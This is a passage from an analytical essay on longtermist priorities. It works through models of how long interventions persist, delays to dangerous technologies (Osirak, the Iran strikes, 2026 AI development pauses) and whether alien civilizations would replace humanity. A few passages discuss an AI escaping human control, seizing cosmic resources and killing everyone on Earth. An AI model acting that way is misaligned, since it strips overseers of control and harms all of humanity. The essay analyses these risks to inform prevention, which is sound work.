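This is the return-rate formula for the plant, with r in place of h and pv in place of the yearly illnesses. For a civilization that spreads through space, Tarsney replaces v with v + wn(t), where w is the yearly value of each settled star system and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. That number grows roughly with the cube of time, but more slowly once settlement spreads beyond the Milky Way into emptier space.

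Tarsney compares $1 million spent on preventing extinction with $1 million spent on health in poor countries, which he assumes buys 10,000 years of healthy life. He counts the benefits of preventing extinction only from 1,000 years from now, and mostly chooses numbers unfavourable to the long-term project. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next 1,000 years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance of survival by p = 2 × 10^−14. He also assumes that Earth supports six billion good lives at a time and each settled star 300 million, and that settlement begins in 1,000 years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

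He finds r much harder to estimate. He thinks it is probably below 1% a year, but can't rule out a rate so low that it hardly matters over 100 trillion years. He therefore calculates the result for many rates, some of which appear below.

| Cancelling events per year | Value if civilization stays on Earth | Value if it spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
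| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

A value of 1 means that the project does as much good as the health spending. If people spread through space, preventing extinction does more good than the health spending when r is below about 0.0135% a year. If they stay on Earth, r must be below about 0.0000012% a year, or roughly one event in 83 million years. In the space model, dividing r by ten can multiply the value by 10,000, because the effect lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars.

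These thresholds depend heavily on p. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much welfare as today, the project is still the better option without space travel as long as r is below 0.6% a year.

As with the return rate, averaging over the possible values of r gives a higher result than using a single middling guess. Tarsney thinks anything below a one in 1,000 chance would be overconfident, both for space settlement and, if it happens, for r being one in a million or lower. Those two chances alone make the project worth about 47 times the health spending. He concludes that preventing extinction is the better choice for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views this result depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains. Someone who chooses this way may be relying on a combination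 of assumptions with a probability of 10^−18 or less.

Grilo's postponed extinctions would lower p in this model, since a world that ends in 2026 instead of 2025 doesn't reach the year 3000, and a low r can't make up for that. Tarsney intends the estimate of p to be very cautious, but it is based on a judgment about what a thousand years of effort could achieve, not on any record of dangers that people have permanently removed.

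### Bringing progress forward

Tarsney's model has only a good state and a bad one, but many disasters would set humanity back without destroying it. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, so the value of changing that future is the area between the old curve and the new one.

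He names four simple changes. An advancement makes everything later happen a fixed number of years sooner. A speed-up makes all later progress faster by a fixed proportion. A gain adds the same amount of value to every later year, and an enhancement multiplies the value of every later year by the same factor. Reducing the risk of extinction instead makes the curve more likely to continue.

For example, suppose the value of a year rises steadily from 1 now to 11 just before humanity ends. The table shows what each change adds if humanity lasts another 1,000 years and if it lasts another 10,000.

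| Change | 1,000-year future | 10,000-year future |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of ten years, same end date | 100 | 100 |
| Advancement of ten years, end also ten years earlier | −10.5 | −10.05 |
| Speed-up of 1%, same end date | 50 | 500 |
| Gain of 0.1 a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 60 | 600 |
| Immediate extinction risk cut by one percentage point | 60 | 600 |

A ten-year advance in progress lasts as long as humanity does, but its value doesn't grow with the length of the future, because it only replaces ten poor years now with ten rich ones at the end. If humanity's end also comes ten years sooner, humanity loses the poor years and gets nothing in return. Ord argues that whether advancing progress is good depends crucially on whether it also brings humanity's end forward, and that we know very little about this.

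The value of preventing a setback also depends on what ends humanity. Suppose a war would put civilization back ten years but do no other lasting damage. If an outside event, such as a change in the Sun, determines when humanity ends, preventing the war is worth about 100 in the table's units, plus the suffering and deaths it avoids at the time. If humanity will end when it invents some fatal technology, the war would delay that invention, so preventing the war slightly reduces the value of the long-run future.

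The online discussion of Ord's essay was about a simpler case, in which all progress arrives exactly one year early. Grilo objected that such a shift is so unlikely and so hard to test that it is useless for deciding what to do. Another participant had argued that how well people live in the year 3000 will depend mostly on how far civilization has developed by then, not on the date, so a head start needn't disappear. Grilo's critic added that even if progress moves at random, jumping ahead still loses the value of the skipped years, as long as the chance of extinction depends only on the level reached and humanity would almost certainly have reached the higher level anyway.

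### Laws that barely passed

Grilo asked for an example of a project whose estimated benefits don't fade within a few centuries. Nobody has measured effects for that long, but there is evidence on laws over a century. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected it in a paper that Cowen (2023) presented in *Persistence in policy*.

Passing a law may not make a lasting difference even if the law stays in force for decades, because voters might have passed it a few years later anyway. Freitas-Groff therefore tracked more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900, and compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5%, so if many more of the measures that passed are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely reason.

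Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Laws passed by Congress and state legislatures showed similar persistence, as did referendums in other countries. So most supporters who lose narrowly don't get their way a little later.

Some proposals that fail pass later. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to local votes on land preservation and found that places where a measure barely failed held about 0.5 more referendums afterwards. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect after 100 years is about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, because they are more likely to pass eventually. Proposals that fail in Congress often pass later too, in a weaker form.

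This gives the plant's owner a reason to seek a legal ban as well as closing the plant. A ban that passes by a few votes could plausibly still make a difference in a hundred years. But even if the law stays in force, it may stop preventing illness long before then because firms evade it or no longer want the chemical.

The evidence can't support claims about much longer periods. If the effect of passing a law fell from 100 percentage points to 40 over a century at a constant rate, it would shrink by about 0.9% a year, and only one ten-thousandth of it would remain after 1,000 years, when Tarsney starts counting. The decline probably slows as the laws that are easiest to repeal disappear, but records that begin in 1900 are too short to show by how much. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions and values are easier to undo than survival, and easier to achieve later if the first attempt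 fails. He therefore thinks preventing extinction may do more good than reforming institutions, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future.

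## Delaying a dangerous technology that others can develop

People who decide not to build a dangerous technology may only delay it, because other laboratories, firms and governments are not bound by that decision and can still build it. A narrowly passed law, by contrast, can still make a difference after a century partly because everyone it covers has to obey it.

### What a delay buys and what it costs

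A delay at least provides years without the technology. If a new weapon would bring a 1% chance of a massacre in every year that it exists, delaying it by ten years avoids ten years of that risk. Other technologies may be dangerous mainly when someone first switches them on, and delaying one of those achieves no more by itself than shoring up the old waste pit.

A delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. Suppose a cheap method of making deadly viruses will arrive in ten years, and a system for producing vaccines within days will arrive in fifteen. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in each of the five years between, the total risk is about 10%. Delaying the virus method by five years removes that risk, and a longer delay removes no more. But if both inventions come from the same research, slowing that research delays both and leaves the five-year gap unchanged.

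A delay also gives governments time to agree on a ban. If there is a 5% chance each year that they ban the virus method and enforce the ban, a ten-year delay gives them about a 40% chance of doing so before the method exists. If the ban held, the benefit of the delay would last beyond those ten years.

But a delay also postpones the technology's benefits. If the technology would save a million lives a year, then for each year of delay a million people die whom it would have saved. In a world of eight billion people, a one-year delay still saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than one in 8,000. That is a small reduction to anyone who thinks the danger is serious, but Grilo puts the entire risk of extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, which is far smaller.

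Development may also pass to less careful people. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 4% if it waits a year, and a careless rival has a 10% chance. If only the first to finish could cause the catastrophe, waiting lowers the risk when the rival's chance of overtaking is below one in six. If that chance is one in two, waiting raises the risk from 5% to 7%.

### Whether every technology arrives in the end

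*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology that once needed a huge programme may need only a tiny effort, and then somebody will make it.

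Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. The conjecture also sets no dates. It would hold whether a weapon arrived next spring or in 2,000 years, so someone can accept it and still think a delay could be very long.

Bostrom thinks that even if every capability is developed, the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear, the laws and customs around them, and whether and how people choose to use them. This is the argument for differential technological development, a term he used in a 2002 paper. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes it as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer.

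When rivals won't cooperate, speeding up the defence has an advantage over delaying the threat. Bringing the vaccine system forward by five years closes the gap just as well as holding back the virus method, and a rival who presses ahead with viruses can't undo it. But defensive and dangerous research can be hard to tell apart, because some inventions, like the asteroid deflector, can serve both purposes.

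### The raid on Osirak

Governments have sometimes bombed other countries' nuclear facilities to delay their development of weapons. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it started operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued that a shorter delay was enough, because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the Gulf War in 1991, and the sanctions and inspections that followed its defeat kept it from ever getting one. If he is right, a temporary delay became permanent because of a war that nobody had planned in 1981.

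In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter reports these views but rejects them because he thinks they use the wrong baseline for what would have happened without the raid. The reactor was poor at making plutonium. Estimates of its yearly output ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. To divert enough for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. If the technicians had reported this, France could have stopped supplying fuel. Iraq also hadn't solved other bomb-design problems, so Reiter thinks it would have had no weapon by 1991 even without the raid.

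He adds that the raid may have made Saddam Hussein more determined. Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and moved the work out of the inspectors' sight. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. A former weapons inspector projected that by 1997 it would have produced enough uranium for three bombs a year. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency had thought the destroyed reactor might produce enough plutonium for one bomb every four years, and only if Iraq evaded inspections. On those figures, the replacement would have been twelve times as productive as the original, an extreme case of the rival plant that turns out dirtier. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for this pattern, in which a raid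 succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, points out that it pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. He grants that a government blocked by inspectors might also have started a secret programme, but thinks the raid probably brought the programme forward.

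In *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 history based on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. She describes Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted by USC Dornsife.

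If Iraq had no weapons programme before 1981, the raid created the threat it was supposed to prevent. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist whom some colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating, though others defend him. Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 can't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it.

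### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before a weapon was imminent, which is also when international law gives the attacker least justification.

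The peacetime result rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and historians dispute the effect of the Iraqi raid, on the Osirak reactor. They add that a strike can also deter suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq after the raid. It is also uncertain what France would have done without the raid. Reiter notes that France had been trying to switch Iraq to safer fuel since the late 1970s, and that François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter nuclear exports, became president a few weeks before the raid.

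In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests as a plausible hypothesis that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. She argues that a state that has barely begun may find rebuilding too expensive. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has powerful people with a stake in doing so, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. She names Iran as a state where an attack might speed up work on a bomb.

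Events have since tested that warning, but the result is not yet clear. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and QOSHE's *Military force may have delayed Iran’s nuclear ambitions* reports that an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at less than six months. After further American and Israeli strikes in 2026, a study based on satellite images concluded that Iran would now need far longer and would be much more likely to fail, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026). The estimates cover different strikes, so they could both be right. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* reports that international inspectors, who might have checked the estimates, had been unable to reach the main sites since before the 2025 war. It concludes that air strikes can stall a nuclear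 programme but can't end one.

Any figure for the delay also assumes that Iran was going to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says that neither the attackers nor the inspectors had presented evidence that Iran had decided to build one. If Iran would not have built a bomb anyway, the strikes delayed only its ability to do so.

### Restraint among AI developers

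AI companies can delay a technology by holding back their own work, which is less likely than bombing to drive a rival underground. In 2022, many people concerned about AI thought slowing it down was hopeless. Katja Grace argued in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they had given up too easily. She listed technologies that people had slowed or abandoned despite their appeal, such as human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI had to be an arms race, since no country gains by being first to build an unsafe system if it would kill everyone, including its builders.

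In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if a careful firm stops alone, the least careful firms set the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay the month before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads it as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises the essay's advice as moving fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

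In September, Amodei called for a slowdown that would provide an extra year or two. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

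Anthropic has at least used some of the delay to prepare. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also continued smaller experiments, which will make up for part of the lost time.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had disclosed it in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

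### How far a pause moves the date

If rivals carry on at their usual speed, a firm that pauses alone can delay a capability by no more than its own lead. After that, the pause affects only who develops it first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial. He put the usual gap between the leading American firms at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. In early 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, had similarly found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of between four and fourteen months.

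The table shows how much later anyone reaches a given capability, assuming the leader is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the nearest Chinese one.

| Who pauses | For six weeks | For one year | For two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading firm | 1.5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| All American firms | 1.5 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Everyone | 1.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |

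A pause would achieve more than this if rivals learn partly by copying the leader, and less if they pick up its customers and researchers. A pause can also use up the leader's advantage. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

On these figures, Anthropic can't gain an extra year or two alone, and neither can all the American firms together unless China also slows down or falls further behind. Amodei supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, which might widen the gap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international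 agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race.

Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. Much of his case depends on the last claim, because if a few careful months are enough to make development safe, a longer delay mainly postpones the benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it.

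Both men want restraint to bind more than one company, which is hard to arrange even within one country. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may legally count as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be allowed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A statute would avoid this problem, and Amodei proposes one that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next.

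### Why catching up is not the same as causing harm

A Chinese developer takes roughly seven months to match an American capability, but the resulting harm may come much later or never. Iran spent more than a year on the threshold of a bomb before Israel struck, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but didn't. China got the bomb in 1964 and has never used it in war. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes the political scientist John Mueller, who thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has had remarkably limited consequences. One accident could discredit that judgment, but so far the evidence supports it better than it supports President Kennedy's fears about a Chinese bomb.

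Similarly, an AI firm that catches up with a rival gains the ability to cause a disaster, but it may be as careful as that rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether anyone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. Whether people lose control of the system depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they are willing to hold it back.

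The return rate for the harm is therefore lower than the rate at which rivals catch up. If two firms a year reach a dangerous capability, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the return rate is about 0.1 a year. The average wait for a catastrophe is ten years, although the first rival arrives within months. The cumulative risk still grows as more firms arrive. Ten firms, each with a 5% chance, together have a 40% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

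This also changes the value of a pause to a firm that expects to lose its lead. In the race described earlier, only the first developer's risk counted. If every developer adds its own risk, a firm that uses six weeks to halve its chance of causing a catastrophe, from 5% to 2.5%, keeps most of that benefit even if a rival passes it. With one rival at 5%, the total risk falls from about 9.8% to 7.4%. The benefit disappears only if the pause leads the rival to take more risk, raising its chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to about 7.4%.

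## If other civilizations would bring about the same outcome

If humanity dies out, or survives but never settles space, another civilization may one day use the matter and energy that humanity could have used. It might produce much of the good that humanity would have produced, and also cause the suffering that humanity would have caused. Human extinction would then be a smaller loss than it seems, and preventing humanity from causing suffering would reduce total suffering by less than it seems.

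Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, applies this to Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war prevents all future generations. Tabarrok argues that signs of intelligent life on a nearby planet would remove most of that difference between the wars for anyone who cares about aliens as well as people, because another civilization would take humanity's place.

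William Kiely replied in a comment on the essay that the two wars would still differ more. Even if aliens limited how far humanity could spread, what people could achieve before meeting them would far exceed everything on Earth today. His conclusion holds unless others would replace almost all of the lost value. If the human future is worth a million times as much as the present generation's lives, and others would make up 84% of it, the net loss from extinction is still 160,000 times the value of those lives.

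### Two hypotheses and a formula

Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, divides the question into two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that, when making decisions, we should assume other civilizations will eventually claim most of the resources humanity could have used. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a human civilization in space would produce about as much value per unit of resources as other civilizations would.

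Suppose humanity's future in space has a value of 1. If humanity never used the resources available to it there, other civilizations would recover a share q of them and get k times as much value from each unit as humanity would. Human survival is then worth 1 − qk, leaving aside its value to people alive today.

| How others would use the resources | No one else comes | Others recover 64% | Others recover 84% |
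|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as humanity's use is good (k = −0.5) | 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| With no value (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as well (k = 0.5) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Equally well (k = 1) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A quarter better (k = 1.25) | 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, human survival makes the distant future slightly worse, because it keeps resources from a civilization that would use them better.

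Riché's main conclusion is that, if both hypotheses hold, people who care about the distant future should worry less about nuclear war and engineered diseases, and more about whether a human civilization in space would have good values. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving to settle space, and that doing so is worth 1. Raising that chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 if nobody would replace humanity, but only 0.0016 if others would later use 84% of the same resources equally well. Making a surviving human civilization 1% better adds 0.009 in both cases. The two projects are therefore worth nearly the same if nobody would replace humanity, but the second is worth more than five times as much if others would.

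### Where the figure of 84% comes from

Nobody has observed another civilization, so Riché relies on a model that Tristan Cook published in 2022. The model simulates when civilizations appear and how they spread. It builds on work by Robin Hanson and three colleagues, who asked why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Their answer, summarised in *An Adventure*, is that expanding civilizations will fill space and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilizations probably control over a third of the universe already.

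Riché uses Cook's results for universes in which we would not yet have seen any other civilization. Across these universes, he takes a weighted average of the share of humanity's resources that would stay unused without humanity. He gets about 16% by measuring areas on one of Cook's published charts, so other civilizations would recover the remaining 84%.

Much depends on the weights, which come from a theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, people should judge a choice by what it causes. Under evidential decision theory, they should also consider what the choice is evidence of, so if exact copies of a person exist in distant parts of a vast universe, she should choose as if she were choosing for all of them.

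The average share of resources that others would recover depends on whose resources we count. Suppose two universes are equally likely. One is nearly empty, with a single copy of humanity that can use 100 units of resources nobody else would reach. The other is crowded, with 100 copies that each get 5 units, and others would recover 90% of those. If we count only our own resources, the empty universe accounts for 100 of the 105 units at stake, and the average recovered share is about 4%. If we count every copy's resources, the crowded universe accounts for 500 of the 600 units, and the average rises to 75%.

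Riché estimates that the recovered share on Cook's model is below 50% under causal decision theory. He argues that someone unsure which theory is right should still act on evidential decision theory, because so many more copies' choices count under it, though he admits that this reasoning isn't fully rigorous. Someone who gave the two theories equal weight and averaged the recovered shares would get between 42% and 67%.

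A causal decision theorist can reach the same average by accepting the self-indication assumption, the view that a person's own existence is evidence for universes that contain more observers like her. The crowded universe in the example is then 100 times as likely as the empty one, so the average is again 75%. But philosophers dispute this assumption too.

### Finnveden's earlier estimate

Lukas Finnveden had made a similar calculation in 2019 and found that others would recover 64%. He began by assuming that life is probably extremely rare. Weighting universes by the number of copies of humanity raises the estimate of how common life is, because there are more copies where life is common, but the absence of visitors lowers it again. By his count, there are about 17 million billion Earth-like planets from which a civilization could have reached our galaxy by now. If even one in a million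 billion had produced a civilization that spread between galaxies, we would expect about 17 arrivals. Together, these adjustments leave a fairly narrow range of plausible frequencies.

Finnveden then simulated civilizations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. He assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that no civilization dies out once it starts traveling between galaxies. On average, humanity was first to reach only 5% of the space within its range. Without humanity, others would eventually have reached 64% of that 5%, and the remaining 36% would have stayed empty.

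The 64% estimate ranges from 49% to 81% under different assumptions about when habitable planets form and how long civilizations take to develop. Finnveden has said he would trust a range of about 30% to 95%. One of his main doubts is whether travel between galaxies is possible. If it isn't, civilizations in other galaxies can't replace humanity.

Finnveden's model and Cook's differ in how civilizations arise. In Finnveden's, each planet gets one chance to pass each step, whereas in Cook's the steps take time. Riché treats Finnveden's figure as the cautious estimate and Cook's as the best guess, but both depend on the same kind of weighting. Without copies, the recovered share in Finnveden's model falls below 1%.

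Neither figure includes the chance of a new civilization evolving on Earth, which may stay habitable for another one or two billion years. Riché quotes MacAskill as saying in 2023 that one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving here after human extinction, and 90% on aliens settling the same region. If those chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that nobody replaces humanity. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written online debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen was more doubtful, finding it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a species that accumulates technology as humans do. Ord thinks it more likely that there are no other civilizations in the region humanity could affect.

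Resources may also decay before anyone else arrives. Riché guesses that accounting for this would lower his estimate from 84% to about 79%, a small change compared with the effect of switching decision theories.

### Whether humanity's future would be better than average

Even if other civilizations would completely replace humanity, human survival still has value if they would use the resources badly. *alien counterfactuals*, a short reply to Tabarrok, makes this point but finds no good evidence yet that humanity is better or worse than average. It suggests using economic history and evolutionary biology to look for ways human society is unusual, but concedes that current models are probably not good enough.

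Riché offers two reasons to expect similarity. We know so little about the far future that learning whether a civilization began with humans may barely change our estimate of its value. And if only certain kinds of species can build a civilization that spreads through space, those that succeed may resemble one another. One reason to expect a difference is that humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals, though they also invented factory farming.

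The disagreement is partly about what value is. If good outcomes are those that fit human values, a human civilization is more likely than an alien one to produce them. If any intelligent being can discover moral truths, as may be the case with mathematical truths, aliens have as good a chance as we do.

In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the researcher Tyler John objected that he has at least some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do. Riché answered that his hypothesis concerns how much value each kind of civilization will produce on average, not how much anyone can change it. John said he had understood that, but that the human future could go many ways and people today can steer it towards the better ones.

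Steering could make human survival much more valuable. If others would recover 84% and use it as well as humanity would by default, survival is worth 0.16. If people could also make the human future 20% better, survival would be worth 0.36, more than twice as much. But other civilizations presumably contain people trying to improve their futures too, and the average already includes their efforts. John's argument therefore supports a higher value for human survival only if people today will steer better than their counterparts elsewhere.

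MacAskill raised a related problem. Suppose humanity's future has value V, and that if everyone worked on it, they could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. If aliens are similar to us, it seems arbitrary to value their future at V rather than V+ or V−. He thinks we should instead compare humanity's prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization. If people can change their future, they should be able to find reasons to think it will be better or worse than that civilization's.

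Riché replied that this probably isn't a serious problem as long as the three values differ by less than about 1%. He expects larger differences only when people become much more certain what their actions will do, for example when choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. This reply weakens his conclusion about priorities. If all of humanity working together could improve its future by only 1%, that would add at most 0.01, while removing a 10% risk of extinction would add 0.016 even with 84% replacement. The case for concentrating on the quality of the future requires people to be able to change it substantially, and if they can, it is harder to assume that the three values are similar.

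MacAskill said he favoured improving the future over preventing extinction partly because another civilization might replace ours, but that this would lower the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché agreed, unless a new civilization would soon appear on Earth or intelligent life is much more common than he estimates.

### Catastrophes that leave room for others

How much others could recover also depends on how humanity ends. A disease that kills every human leaves space open to anyone who comes later. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* argues that an AI that escapes human control would probably keep the resources for itself. If its use of them has no value, all the value of humanity's future is lost, whereas the disease destroys only 1 − qk of it. If the replacements would be as good as humanity,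 the AI catastrophe is about 2.8 times as bad as the disease on Finnveden's figure and about six times as bad on Riché's.

A commenter on the post doubts that we can be so sure an AI catastrophe would involve a single system that expands into space. If half of such catastrophes would leave space open to other civilizations, the average loss on Riché's figure is 0.58, about 3.6 times the loss from the disease. But an AI that did expand might also take space from civilizations that humanity would have left alone, making the loss larger than humanity's own future.

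Riché suggests that developers could give early AI systems a preference against settling space and remove it once they were confident the systems were safe. This precaution makes sense mainly if replacement is likely. It wouldn't save any human lives, but if an AI killed everyone on Earth and stayed there, other civilizations could still recover 84% of the resources.

### If others would spread the suffering

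People with a suffering-focused view might hope that humanity never settles space, because a larger civilization could contain far more suffering. Suppose settlement would cause 100 units of suffering. If other civilizations would take 84% of the resources humanity left unused, and cause as much suffering per unit of resources, then not settling would prevent only 16 units of suffering.

The delay before other civilizations arrive prevents more suffering only if some of the resources are lost in the meantime. If the others would use the same store of energy later, the delay only postpones the suffering. But stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their light. If a tenth of the usable starlight is gone by the time others arrive, the delay prevents another 8.4 units, for a total of 24.4. Riché guesses that others might arrive at any time from almost immediately to 40 billion years later,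 so the delay could prevent much more than this or almost nothing.

Refraining could increase suffering. If others would cause 1.5 times as much suffering with each unit of resources, they would cause 126 units where humanity would have caused 100. Refraining breaks even if they would cause 1/q times as much per unit of resources, which is about 1.2 times on Riché's figure and 1.6 times on Finnveden's.

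The evidential reasoning behind the 84% may also count against that figure here. If a human decision to refrain is evidence that similar civilizations will refrain too, fewer will be left to take humanity's place. This assumes that our decision is evidence about civilizations that aren't exact copies of ours, which is a stronger assumption than the one behind Riché's estimate.

People who want to reduce suffering could also settle space themselves and try to cause little of it. Their choice would resemble that of George, the chemist who could take a weapons job to keep out someone more zealous. Refraining from settlement leaves 84 units of suffering, so settlement that caused only 30 would be much better. People could also bargain with neighbouring civilizations. Finnveden imagines trading with one that experiments on conscious minds so that it uses something like anaesthesia.

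A settlement intended to be humane might not turn out that way. If failure meant the original 100 units, settling would still be better unless the chance of failure exceeded 77%. If failure could mean 1,000 units, refraining would be better if that chance exceeded about 6%.
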